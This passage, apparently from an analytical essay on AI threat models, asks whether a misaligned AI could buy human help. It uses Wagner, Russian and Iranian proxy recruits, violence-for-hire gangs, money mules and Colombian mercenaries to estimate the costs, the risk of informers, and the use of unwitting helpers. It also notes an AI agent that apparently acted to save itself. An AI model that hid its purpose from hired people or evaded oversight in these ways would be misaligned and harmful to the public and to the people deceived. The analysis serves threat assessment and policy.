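Thousands of Wagner fighters in Mali were reluctant to submit to Russia's defense ministry, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Wagner Out, Africa Corps In* (2025). A power-sharing compromise in early 2024 changed little. Fatimah's *Russia's Wagner Group leaves Mali, Africa Corps will stay* (2025) reports that Wagner announced its departure in June 2025, after more than three and a half years in the country. Africa Corps, the ministry's replacement force, stayed. Diplomats expected it to take on most of the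 Russian personnel, according to The Moscow Times' *Wagner Replaced by Russia's Africa Corp in Mali, Diplomatic Sources Say* (2025). Notte (2025) describes the new force as largely a restructured and rebranded Wagner, with many of the same fighters.

The Central African Republic is the exception. Wagner's fighters there never signed contracts with the ministry, according to Notte. After months of negotiation, Wagner and Africa Corps agreed that Wagner would keep its security and business contracts and Africa Corps would reduce its presence in the capital, according to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026). Seneweb's *En Centrafrique, le groupe Wagner investit "les moindres espaces possibles"* (2026) reports that Wagner has won gold and diamond contracts and now makes beer, soft drinks and cheap vodka. More than three years after the mutiny,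 Wagner could still bargain with the ministry because it had a local client and its own income.

Putin survived Prigozhin's mutiny because he had more than money to use against it. He could call on other troops, a security service, the courts and a neighbouring president, and the mutineers had homes and relatives within the state's reach. A payer that relied on a single hired force would have had no other troops to stop the mutineers at the Oka River.

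### Would people desert an AI that threatened everyone?

A ruler's soldiers could expect to share in his victory, but an AI that intended to kill or subjugate humanity would threaten its own guards too. One might therefore expect them to desert as soon as they understood what it was doing. Fear would lower δ, because a guard who might soon be killed has less reason to value next year's wages, and raise B, because stopping the AI might save his life.

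However, quitting would cost the guard his pay without making him any safer, because the AI would still be there. To save himself, he would have to inform on the AI or disable it. Suppose he values his life at $5 million, thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will kill everyone, and thinks that reporting it has a 10% chance of preventing this. Reporting is then worth $50,000 to him, more than the $38,000 his job is worth. If he puts the danger at only 1%, reporting is worth $5,000 and he stays. These sums leave out the fear of revenge, as well as the lives of his family and everyone else, which many people would value more than the money.

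The argument fails if the guard doesn't know what he is working for. He might also hear the truth and not believe it, because the warning would probably come from a government or a journalist, and his employer would have good reason to offer a harmless explanation. Even a clear public accusation may not stop people quickly. Wagner's column kept driving for hours after Putin called the march treason.

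People sometimes keep contributing to something they believe is dangerous. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. Many of these researchers were helping to develop AI. A guard for a hostile AI would lack some of their reasons, such as the hope that their research would do good or make the technology safer. But he could easily tell himself, as some of them might, that the danger was remote and that somebody else would take the job if he left.

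Some helpers might expect the AI to treat them well, like the allies in Holden Karnofsky's scenario who hope for a better position once AIs are in charge. Wagner persuaded prisoners to risk death in Ukraine by promising them freedom, so people with poor alternatives may take a very dangerous offer. But a promise of good treatment later has the same weakness as a promise of payment after the job. An AI that no longer needed its guards would have no obvious reason to spare them, so a guard who realised this should discount the promise heavily. The promise is more believable if the AI wants control and expects to keep needing human workers. Mass desertion therefore seems more likely in threat models that end in extinction than in those where an AI rules over people.

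Deserting can also be dangerous when colleagues can't trust one another. During Wagner's march, one fighter shot two comrades. He testified at his trial that all three had deserted and meant to surrender, but that he overheard the others planning to kill him because they thought he would report them. A court sentenced him to 16 years in prison.

### Rewards and amnesties

A state can try to make defection more attractive by offering money, a pardon or both. A reward adds directly to B. A pardon matters because a guard who has broken the law may go to prison if he comes forward. If he sees a 50% chance of a sentence that he would pay $150,000 to avoid, a $100,000 reward is worth only $25,000 to him, and he keeps his $38,000 job. With immunity the reward is worth the full $100,000. (Staying carries a risk of arrest too, which would make the offer look better.)

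Some of the best evidence comes from price-fixing cartels, whose members, like hired people, cooperate mainly for money. In 1993 the United States Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy had raised the rate of detection by about 60% and reduced the formation of new cartels by a similar proportion. He inferred this from the cartels that investigators discovered, because undiscovered cartels can't be counted.

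Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested the same idea in a 2012 laboratory experiment in which participants could agree to fix prices. Immunity alone discouraged cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. When informers also received a reward, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell. But executives who report a cartel seldom risk violent retaliation, so the results may overstate how readily people hired for violent work would inform.

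Governments have also bought information about violent people. The American programme Rewards for Justice has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984. One was a young man whom Ramzi Yousef, the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had tried to recruit. His information led to Yousef's arrest in Pakistan in 1995. In 2003 the United States paid $30 million for the tip that led its troops to Saddam Hussein's sons. But no one in Osama bin Laden's household claimed the $25 million reward for him, though it was on offer for almost ten years. The people sheltering him had ties of belief and kinship that a hired guard would lack.

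A list of payments doesn't show how often rewards fail. Large bounties also attract false accusations, and after 2001 some Afghans and Pakistanis handed over men whom the United States eventually released without charge. An offer may also not reach the people it is meant for. In 1953, during the Korean War, the United States offered $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 jet. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, landed one in the South that September and received the money, but said he had not heard of the offer before he defected.

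South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi programme offered amnesty to communist fighters and supporters, and recorded nearly 200,000 defections between 1963 and 1971. Most of the defectors were low-ranking, and some had never fought or later rejoined the communists. The programme reduced the other side's manpower and produced useful intelligence, but it didn't stop the North from winning the war. A hired operation of twenty people would be more vulnerable, since even one low-ranking defector might know where it was.

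People who consider such an offer have to trust the state to honour it. Ukraine paid $500,000 to Maksym Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who brought over a helicopter in 2023, but gunmen killed him in Spain six months later. Prigozhin had a public promise that he would not face prosecution, and future mutineers will remember that he died in a plane crash two months after his mutiny. Ordinary Wagner fighters had more reason to trust the settlement because Russia still needed soldiers, and many of them went on working for it under new contracts.

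## Hiring people who do not know whom they serve

Rewards and pardons tempt only people who have something to tell. A payer can therefore reduce the danger from informers by using unwitting helpers, who don't know what the task is for or who is paying for it. Some know they are committing a crime but don't know who ordered it, while others believe the job is harmless.

### What ignorance saves and what it costs

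Someone who knows only the payer's username has little information to sell. The gain from betrayal (B in the loyalty condition) is therefore small, and the payer needs to pay very little for loyalty.

If the payer also hides the crime, people no longer want extra pay for risking arrest. In the earlier example, that would cut the lowest possible offer from $7,000 to $2,000 for a trusted payer, and from $23,300 to about $6,700 for a payer trusted only 30%. The payer can also hire people who would never knowingly help a hostile state or AI.

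People who don't know what a job is for can't use their judgement. A courier who thinks a crate holds spare parts may leave it with a neighbour. The payer has to foresee such problems or tell the courier more.

Splitting a job among several people makes it harder to finish. If it has five parts, and each person has an 80% chance of doing theirs properly, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Hiring two people for every part would raise that to about 82%, provided that one person's failure didn't make another's more likely. That takes ten people instead of five, and somebody still has to fit the parts together. If they have to do it on site, they will probably work out what the parts are for.

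### Russia's recruits in Europe

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia has since paid strangers, many of them recruited through the messaging app Telegram, to do much of the officers' work, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Moscow denies this. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) describes how Russian intelligence has shifted from a few careful operations to many cheap ones.

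*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (ICCT, 2026), by researchers from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. They include arson, explosives, vandalism and failed plots. Of the 172 participants identified, about 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, 44 had criminal records and 11 were under 18.

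Money was the main motive. Twenty-six of the 172 clearly supported the Kremlin, but most of those 26 were still willing to take payment. People who travelled to another country for a job typically received a few hundred euros. Committed supporters often received several thousand, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks. One network of Telegram channels offered £2,500 for burning a British police vehicle. Lithuanian prosecutors said that a Ukrainian teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 had hoped for €10,000 and a BMW.

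Recruits often began with simple jobs for very little money, and both the jobs and the pay grew over time. This partly solves the commitment problem, since someone who has received a few small payments has some reason to expect the next one.

It isn't known how many of the 172 were unwitting. All but one of the 26 Kremlin supporters knew they were working for Russian intelligence, but many of the youngest recruits didn't know who the real client was.

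The share of plots that the authorities stopped is also uncertain. An earlier version of the count, which DW reported, covered 110 acts up to July 2025. Of these, 89 went ahead and 21 (19%) were foiled. The true share is probably higher because intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop.

It is also impossible to calculate what share of recruits get caught, because the 172 are only the people investigators identified, and no one knows how many they missed. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but the ICCT count attributes only 15 German incidents to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the police rarely find out who was responsible.

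Most of the damage has been limited. ACLED's *Behind the lines* (2025), a study of sabotage by both Russia and Ukraine, found a steady run of minor acts and few major ones. But in May 2024 a fire destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops, and Poland later blamed Russian intelligence. That July, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. One of those devices could have brought down an aircraft. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland later faced terrorism-related charges, and cites a report that the parcels may have been a trial run for attacks on transatlantic cargo flights.

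In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly escaped. One of the three reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier attack on a factory. For the most dangerous jobs, payers seem to rely more on people they already know, or on equipment that a state supplies.

### Are the recruits disposable?

Journalists and officials often call these recruits "disposable". A German security source told reporters for OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* that the recruits were "cheap, fast and safe", presumably meaning safe for Russia.

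Schuurman's *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026) studied 145 low-level agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations and over a quarter had worked in more than one country. A Moscow Times commentary, *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), argues that calling these agents disposable draws attention away from recruits who haven't been caught and are moving on to more complex tasks.

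Rehiring the same recruits makes betrayal less attractive to them, because they can expect more work, and experience probably makes them better at the job. But they also learn more about how the operation works and meet more of the people in it. About 90% of the people in the ICCT count acted with at least one other person, so few were as isolated as the word "disposable" implies.

Schuurman's article, *Russia's low-level agents*, describes the networks as hierarchical and divided into compartments, apparently so that Russia could deny involvement. Careless Russian intelligence officers often undermined that deniability.

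The intermediaries are a further weak point. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that Russian military intelligence has used people from Wagner to recruit amateurs, which lets it run more operations cheaply but with some loss of competence and secrecy. One intermediary can also recruit many people. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a Cuban-born dance teacher who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024, so anyone who caught him would have had a lead to all of them.

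### Two arson cases in London

On 20 March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. They sent a video of the fire to Dylan Earl, who was 20 and had arranged the attack for Wagner over Telegram. Sahuquillo reports that British investigators concluded the men who lit the fire didn't know they were working for Russia. Earl did know, but accounts differ on who made first contact. Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted him through Telegram, whereas ICCT lists him among those who approached Russian intelligence themselves.

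The fire caused about £1 million of damage. In messages that prosecutors produced in court, Earl's contact complained that Earl had rushed the job without approval and said it would now be impossible to pay for it. Earl went to prison for 17 years. According to Novinite, European intelligence services gradually mapped the wider network after the case, so keeping the arsonists ignorant didn't protect the people above Earl for long.

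In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, set three fires for a Telegram contact he knew as "El Money". The targets were a car that had belonged to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the front doors of two properties connected with him. The judge found that Lavrynovych had never met the man who hired him and didn't ask why he wanted the fires (Central Criminal Court, *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors*, 2026).

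For the first fire, Lavrynovych brought a helper, Petro Pochynok, who hadn't been told what the job was. Once the car was burning, Lavrynovych handed him a phone and asked him to film it. Pochynok realised what was going on, recorded two seconds and ran. El Money sent Lavrynovych back the next day for better footage, but the car was gone, and Lavrynovych wasn't paid.

After being cheated over the first fire, Lavrynovych set fire to two occupied buildings within the next five days, although the condition for accepting a job suggests that he would demand more next time or refuse. Arab News' *Two men convicted of plot to torch houses* reports that the court heard he never received anything for any of the three fires. He was so short of money that he couldn't always feed himself properly, and he wanted to pay for his father's medical treatment. The judge also accepted that he had a low level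 of intellectual functioning. A payer who looks for desperate people may find some who keep trusting a promise after it has been broken.

Police arrested Lavrynovych on 13 May, the day after the third fire. Four days later they caught Stanislav Carpiuc, the friend who had recruited Pochynok, as he was about to fly to Romania. Lavrynovych received a seven-year sentence and Carpiuc two years. The jury acquitted Pochynok, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026).

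The fires injured nobody, and police caught the man who set them within a week, but the payer, El Money, has still not been publicly identified. Although he wrote in Russian, the judge spoke only of "some unknown cause", and the Home Office didn't answer when journalists asked whether the government would blame Russia, CFJC Today reports.

Police now cite recruiters' broken promises of payment to deter people from accepting such work. In the Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced over arson targeting Prime Minister’s properties* (2026), Commander Helen Flanagan warns anyone who gets such an offer that "you will not get paid as you are promised". If people believe her, every anonymous payer will find it harder to hire, including those who intend to pay. Such cases are still reaching the courts. Euronews' *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot* (2026)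 reported another conviction in August.

### Iranian recruitment in Israel

Iran has recruited Israelis in a similar way. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said it had uncovered 13 serious cases of spying for Iran in 2024 and that prosecutors had charged 27 Israelis. Many recruits started with small tasks such as spraying graffiti or putting up posters, and their handlers later asked some to commit arson or murder. None of the murder plots Israel announced that year succeeded.

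Some of these people knew whom they were serving. In October 2024 the authorities announced the arrest of seven Israelis from the north of the country, who they said had carried out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing air bases, for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Investigators said the group knew Iran was behind the work. The operation was long and productive, but it used witting recruits and paid them much more than most of Russia's recruits receive.

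In another case, Iranian intelligence officers smuggled Moti Maman, a businessman in his seventies, into Iran to discuss assassinations. He asked for $1 million in advance. They refused and gave him €5,000 for coming to the meetings. Meeting face to face did not solve the commitment problem, because neither side would risk going first. An Israeli court sentenced Maman to ten years in prison in 2025.

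### Teenagers hired to kill

Criminal gangs in Sweden have gone further than Russia or Iran in using strangers for killings, and the practice has spread to neighbouring countries. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls it "violence as a service". *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) explains that gangs recruit and instruct young people online, which shields whoever ordered the attack. As of April 2026, Sweden couldn't prosecute children under 15 (Blackburn, 2026, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*), so L, the loss from getting caught, is much smaller for them than for an adult.

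Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM in April 2025, which now covers 11 countries. It made 280 arrests in its first year. By June 2026 it had identified more than 1,500 people linked to such violence, mostly suspects and their associates, and more than 15,000 online accounts, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026).

Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) breaks down the first 193 arrests, which give some idea of how well the arrangement protects the people at the top. Police had arrested 84 suspected recruiters, 63 alleged perpetrators and 40 people who had helped them, but only six people suspected of ordering the violence. This doesn't prove that the people at the top are safer, because there are fewer of them to catch. The recruiter arrests are more informative because they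 show that police can get at least one step beyond the person who commits the violence.

The young recruits generally know they are being asked to hurt someone, even if they don't know who is paying. They often lack skill. In March 2025 a teenage gunman in Stockholm killed a 16-year-old who was on his way back from the gym, and detectives told the boy's mother that her son had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

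Some organisers try to make up for their recruits' inexperience. In August and September 2026 police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports that one of them, a 21-year-old Swede, allegedly gave young people guns and explosives and taught them to use them, and that police suspect him of involvement in about 20 serious violent offences. If the allegations are right, he had the expertise his recruits lacked, but he also became someone the police could find.

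### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In the strongest known case of apparent deception, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, with a nerve agent. They said they had thought it was a practical joke. On 13 February 2017 they approached him in a busy terminal at Kuala Lumpur airport, smeared a liquid on his face and hurried away. The liquid was VX, one of the most toxic chemical weapons ever made, and he died on the way to hospital.

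Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were appearing in a prank show. Aisyah told an Indonesian diplomat that she had received 400 Malaysian ringgit, about $90, and that she thought the liquid was something like baby oil.

Their handlers had spent weeks making the story believable. North Korean men posing as Japanese or South Korean met the women in person, said they made prank videos, and paid them to play harmless tricks on strangers in public. The women said the men were also at the airport on the day of the attack, where they pointed out Kim and supplied the liquid. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia within hours. The attack therefore involved at least two trained people for each woman who carried it out.

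Prosecutors argued that the women had known what they were doing. Security cameras showed both of them hurrying off to wash their hands, which suggested that they knew the liquid was dangerous. The defence replied that anyone would want to wash off an oily liquid. Huong also went back to the airport two days later, where police arrested her. She would hardly have gone back if she had known she had taken part in an assassination.

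In August 2018 a judge ruled that there was enough evidence for both women to answer the murder charge. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the case against Aisyah, and the court released her without formally acquitting her. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to the lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. She received a sentence of three years and four months from the date of her arrest and went home in May. The four men were never tried, and no court decided whether the women had told the truth.

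If the women who killed Kim Jong-nam with VX did not know what they were doing, then a person can carry out even a murder unwittingly. But their part took only a few seconds and closely resembled what they had practised. People who knew the plan did the difficult work, such as making the VX, handling it safely and finding Kim. The women's ignorance also didn't conceal the payer, since North Korea was suspected almost immediately.

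### Money mules

Far more people help move stolen money. A money mule receives the proceeds of a crime in a bank account and passes them on, usually keeping a small share. Some mules believe they have found an office job or are helping someone they met online, while others know or suspect that the money is stolen.

In a joint operation in the second half of 2023, Europol and police in 26 countries identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for every recruiter. They made 1,013 arrests, including those of recruiters, which is fewer than one arrest for every ten mules identified.

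| Kind of work | People identified | Period | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage in Europe linked to Russia | 172 | Four years to February 2026 | 4 |
| Spying for Iran in Israel | 27 charged | 2024 | 2 |
| Violence for hire in 11 European countries | More than 1,500, including associates | April 2025 to June 2026 | About 110 |
| Passing on stolen money | 10,759 | June to November 2023 | About 1,800 |

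The gap between the numbers of money mules and saboteurs is so large that differences in counting probably don't explain all of it. Those differences are real, because the figures come from places of very different sizes and depend on how hard the police were looking, and banks can spot a suspicious transfer more easily than police can trace an arsonist. But a mule needs only a bank account, does a few minutes' work at home and can easily believe the job is legal, while setting fire to a building is much harder to pass off as ordinary work. An AI that needed many small, similar tasks done remotely would have a large pool of people to draw on, as the applications for suspicious jobs on RentAHuman also suggest.

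### Who is guilty when the helper didn't know?

Under English law, someone who tricks another person into committing a crime is guilty of it as if they had done it themselves. The person they tricked, whom the law calls an "innocent agent", isn't guilty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

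The principle protects people who don't know about the crime, but not those who merely don't know who is paying. Lavrynovych was guilty of arson regardless of who El Money was. A helper must at least know the essential facts of a crime to be guilty of assisting it, although Krook notes that someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing.

Responsibility normally falls on whoever planned the crime. It can't fall on an AI, because the law doesn't treat software as a person or recognise it as having intentions. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make a lot of money. The AI sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the hired people may have thought the business was legitimate. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this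 kind of situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

Krook works through five scenarios to see how wide the gap is: a misaligned AI agent, a criminal user, an unknown user, a group of users, and a team of AI agents. In each he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds that only the user who sets out to commit a crime is clearly liable. In ten of the outcomes, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine he finds none.

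Counting all nine makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of them are the AI itself, which the law has no way to prosecute in any scenario. Justice also requires only that someone involved is guilty, and in all five scenarios the hired person could be convicted if they knew about the crime. The gap is real when the hired people don't know about the crime and the user is either innocent or impossible to find. A misaligned AI would be in that position if it hired unwitting helpers for its own purposes.

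Krook rejects the idea of punishing AI systems, since a copy could carry on elsewhere and nobody knows what punishment would mean for one. He would place the responsibility on people instead:

- Users and hired people would face strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that have become common knowledge.
- Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would become a crime.
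- Courts could infer a developer's state of mind from its policies and systems, as Australian law already allows for companies, so that nobody would have to find one guilty employee.
- Developers would also face strict liability for harm on a scale that threatens society as a whole.

He also expects that courts may in time require hired people to make reasonable checks before they accept a suspicious job from an AI.

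Strict liability for hired people is the most doubtful of these proposals. It would make them warier, which would raise the price of unwitting help. But someone hired for one harmless-looking part of a crime may have no way to tell what the other parts are, and punishing people for missing what they couldn't have noticed is unfair and deters nobody. Strict liability could also discourage people from coming forward when they realise what they have done, and they may be the best witnesses.

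Making developers liable seems more useful against a misaligned AI, because a developer can take precautions before releasing the system. The threat of liability would not restrain an AI that had already escaped. Krook's reforms also focus on users, developers and hired people rather than on the platforms where the hiring happens.

### How far up the levels unwitting helpers have reached

Unwitting helpers can run errands, and the money mules show that they can do so in large numbers. In most recorded cases of a single harmful act, such as burning a building or killing someone, the person knew they were committing a crime but not for whom. Cases in which the person seems to have believed the act was harmless are much rarer, and the best-documented one needed several trained handlers on the spot.

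One case offers some evidence that a misaligned AI could hire someone to run a site. Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops running in her Arizona home so that remote workers overseas could pass as Americans. The workers were North Koreans who had taken jobs at more than 300 American companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million in about three years. An American court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. She knew that the workers were using false identities, but none of the crimes she admitted required her to know that they were North Korean. A misaligned AI would need much the same service to keep a room full of computers running, but Chapman's operation was much smaller than a data centre and nobody had to defend it.

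Deception has also brought people into an armed force, though not all of them stayed. In 2024 Colombian journalists reported that a company had recruited several hundred former soldiers, many of whom expected to guard oil installations in the United Arab Emirates but were instead sent toward Sudan's civil war. Some refused to go on and returned home, while others stayed and fought. Fighters may not know who is ultimately paying them, but they soon find out that they are in a war. These men were already trained, and the company could move them across borders and had an army to deliver them to.

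There is no public case of a hidden, hostile payer using unwitting helpers as an industrial workforce. Industrial work might be easier to disguise than fighting, because most of it is legal and people in ordinary factories, such as electricians, seldom know who ultimately owns the factory and have no reason to ask. But the managers, accountants and lawyers have to tell banks and governments who the owner is, so they would need either a convincing answer or a reason to lie.

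## How many people a given sum can hire

Even a payer whom everyone trusts and nobody betrays will eventually run out of money. A rough formula gives the number of people it can hire before then:

N = F / (c·k·T)

F is the payer's funds, c is the average monthly pay per person and T is the number of months. k is a multiplier that covers the payer's other costs, such as food, transport, equipment, insurance and intermediaries' fees. If k = 3, the payer spends two dollars on these other costs for every dollar of pay.

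Suppose pay is $2,500 a month, about the least that Colombian veterans have earned for fighting in Sudan, and the total cost per person is three times pay (k = 3). Each person then costs $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. A payer with $1 billion could hire about 11,000 people for a year, and one with $10 million could hire about 110.

The same $10 million would pay for 400,000 errands at $25 each, the median price on RentAHuman in February 2026, but this excludes the cost of running the AI. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an AI agent called Cass a payment card and asked it to buy 50 paperclips. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass ran up more than $100 in usage costs and never got past the websites' bot checks. If arranging each errand cost another $100, the $10 million would cover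 only 80,000.

### Estimating the multiplier

The simplest way to estimate k is to divide what a payer spent by what the hired people earned. In 2007 a congressional committee reported that the security company Blackwater charged the American government $1,222 a day for a guard in Iraq. The company's founder, Erik Prince, said guards earned about $500 a day, which gives a k of about 2.4. The government also provided bases and military support that weren't on Blackwater's bill.

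Wagner's costs give a similar figure. On 27 June 2023, four days after the company's mutiny began, Vladimir Putin announced what it had cost the state since May 2022. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* lists 70.4 billion roubles of basic pay, 15.9 billion of bonuses and 110.2 billion for insurance. The total is 2.8 times the basic pay, or 2.3 times the pay including bonuses. Putin had a motive to exaggerate how much Yevgeny Prigozhin owed the state, but if he inflated all three figures by the same proportion, these ratios would stay the same.

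Insurance cost more than wages because so many fighters died. Wagner promised families 5 million roubles for each death, so the insurance money would have covered about 22,000 deaths. Prigozhin said that about 20,000 of his men had died in the battle for Bakhmut alone. A payer could reduce k by refusing to compensate families, but recruits who knew this would probably ask for higher wages. The ratio leaves out weapons and ammunition, so a force that had to buy them would have a higher k.

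| k | People hired for a year with $10 million | With $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 333 | 33,300 |
| 2 | 167 | 16,700 |
| 3 | 111 | 11,100 |
| 5 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 33 | 3,300 |

A k of 1 would suit people who work from home with their own equipment and need no manager. A force with helicopters might need a k of 5 or 10.

Pay varies even more than k. At Blackwater's daily rate, $1 billion would hire only about 2,200 guards for a year. Executive Outcomes' contract in Angola came to about $6,700 per man per month, or roughly $15,000 in today's money, twice the $7,500 in the example.

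Pay also tends to rise as a payer hires more people, because the most willing recruits come first. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage increase in willing recruits when pay rises by 1%. If ε is constant, the pay needed to hire N people grows in proportion to N^(1/ε). The number of people a budget F can hire therefore grows in proportion to F^(ε/(1+ε)), which is more slowly than the budget itself.

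Suppose the first 111 recruits accept $2,500 a month and ε = 2. When the budget grows a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, the headcount grows by a factor of only 100^(2/3), or about 21.5. The payer gets 2,400 people instead of 11,100 and has to pay each of them $11,600 a month. Nobody has measured ε for people willing to fight for an unknown payer. For ordinary legal work, the reduction in headcount would be small, because 11,000 people are a tiny part of the world's workforce.

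Distrust also reduces the headcount. If recruits thought they had only a 30% chance of getting paid, $1 billion would hire about 3,300 of them. The effect would be smaller for people on a monthly wage, who risk only a month's pay because they can leave after the first missed payday.

### Colombian fighters in Sudan

Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that the United States has accused of genocide. The RSF reportedly has tens of thousands of fighters, but most have little training. After decades of internal conflict, Colombia has many veterans who can use drones and artillery, and most of its professional soldiers retire by about 40.

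The pay was far better than most of them could get at home. One former soldier said the Colombians earned $2,500 to $4,000 a month, up to six times their army pension, according to an AFP investigation carried by The New Arab, *From the Andes to Darfur* (2025). The Colombian news site La Silla Vacía found that contracts typically offered $2,600 to privates and $3,400 to sergeants, in a report republished by Eritrea Focus.

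The recruiters deceived many of the men about the job, but one of the two contractors interviewed by Human Rights Watch said the recruiters had told him he was going to a war. Good pay was apparently enough to attract at least some veterans without deceiving them. Others turned the work down, including a drone specialist interviewed by AFP. He had accepted a job in Dubai, then learned that he would go on to "Africa", and withdrew after a friend warned him that this probably meant Sudan.

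The fighters were recruited and paid through several intermediaries. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Network Recruiting Colombians to Fight in Sudan’s Civil War* describes a recruitment agency in Bogotá called A4SI, a company in Panama that signed contracts and received money for A4SI, and a second Bogotá agency that handled the payroll and exchanged currency. Human Rights Watch concluded that Global Security Services Group, a security firm in Abu Dhabi with close links to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), appeared to have hired the men. The UAE denies supporting either side in the war.

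If three companies in a chain like this each took a 10% fee from what they received, about 73 cents of each dollar would reach the fighters. The payer would have to spend about $1.37 to deliver $1 of pay, before buying any food or weapons.

The contractors were also paid for time away from the front. One contractor had a one-year contract with 30 days of holiday. The other spent about ten days at a base in Somalia and another 20 training in the UAE before he reached Sudan. Someone with both the holiday and the delays would spend only ten months of the year in Sudan, so each month there would cost 20% more.

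The recruiters saved money by breaking their promises. They had offered a $5,000 bonus every two months, which would have nearly doubled a private's pay, but the four returned fighters who spoke to La Silla Vacía said it never came. Many others reported receiving less than their agreed wages or nothing at all. The four men had all asked to go home soon after arriving. One of them, identified in the report as Héctor, estimated that about 80 Colombians had left and 350 to 380 were still fighting. If he was right, nearly a fifth of those who had gone to Sudan had left by the spring of 2025, within months of the first company's arrival.

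Héctor said that men he took to be Libyan soldiers had collected the recruits' passports on the way and told them they could get home only by finishing the journey to the RSF. An AI paying from a distance would need someone on the spot to keep recruits from leaving. The broken promises hurt the recruiters' reputation. One contractor told Human Rights Watch that they had changed their company's name because so many people had complained about the old one.

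Estimates of the force's size vary widely. Human Rights Watch reports at least 300 men by September 2025. The figure in Sudan Tribune's *Over 850 foreign mercenaries backing Sudan’s RSF, military sources say* (2026) includes foreigners of every nationality. United Nations investigators documented the deployment of up to 2,000 Colombians, according to Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (2026). The UN figure might include everyone who has served since 2024, while the others might be closer to the number present at one time. A former business partner of Álvaro Quijano, the retired colonel who ran the recruitment, told AFP that Quijano had meant to send 2,500.

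At an average of $3,000 a month, pay would come to about $11 million a year for 300 men and $72 million for 2,000. With k = 3, the total would be between $32 million and $216 million.

Even the higher sum is small for a war, and the Colombians seem to have made a real difference. They flew drones, fired artillery and trained RSF fighters, including children. The Treasury says they supported the RSF's capture of the city of El Fasher in October 2025 after an 18-month siege, and the RSF then carried out mass killings there. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that UN investigators placed some Colombians at operations around the city, and that the UAE's mission in Geneva rejected allegations of involvement in the war.

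The few hundred Colombians joined a much larger army that already had territory and airfields. They could not have besieged a city for 18 months on their own.

### What large hired forces had besides money

Much larger hired forces have existed, but their payers all had the resources of a government.

| Force | Size | Known cost | What the payer had besides money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wagner, May 2022 to May 2023 | About 50,000 in Ukraine at its height | $2.3 billion in pay and insurance | Prisons to recruit from, and the Russian army's weapons and supplies |
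| American contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2002 to 2011 | More than 260,000 at their height | $206 billion in contracts and grants | Bases, aircraft, courts and an army |
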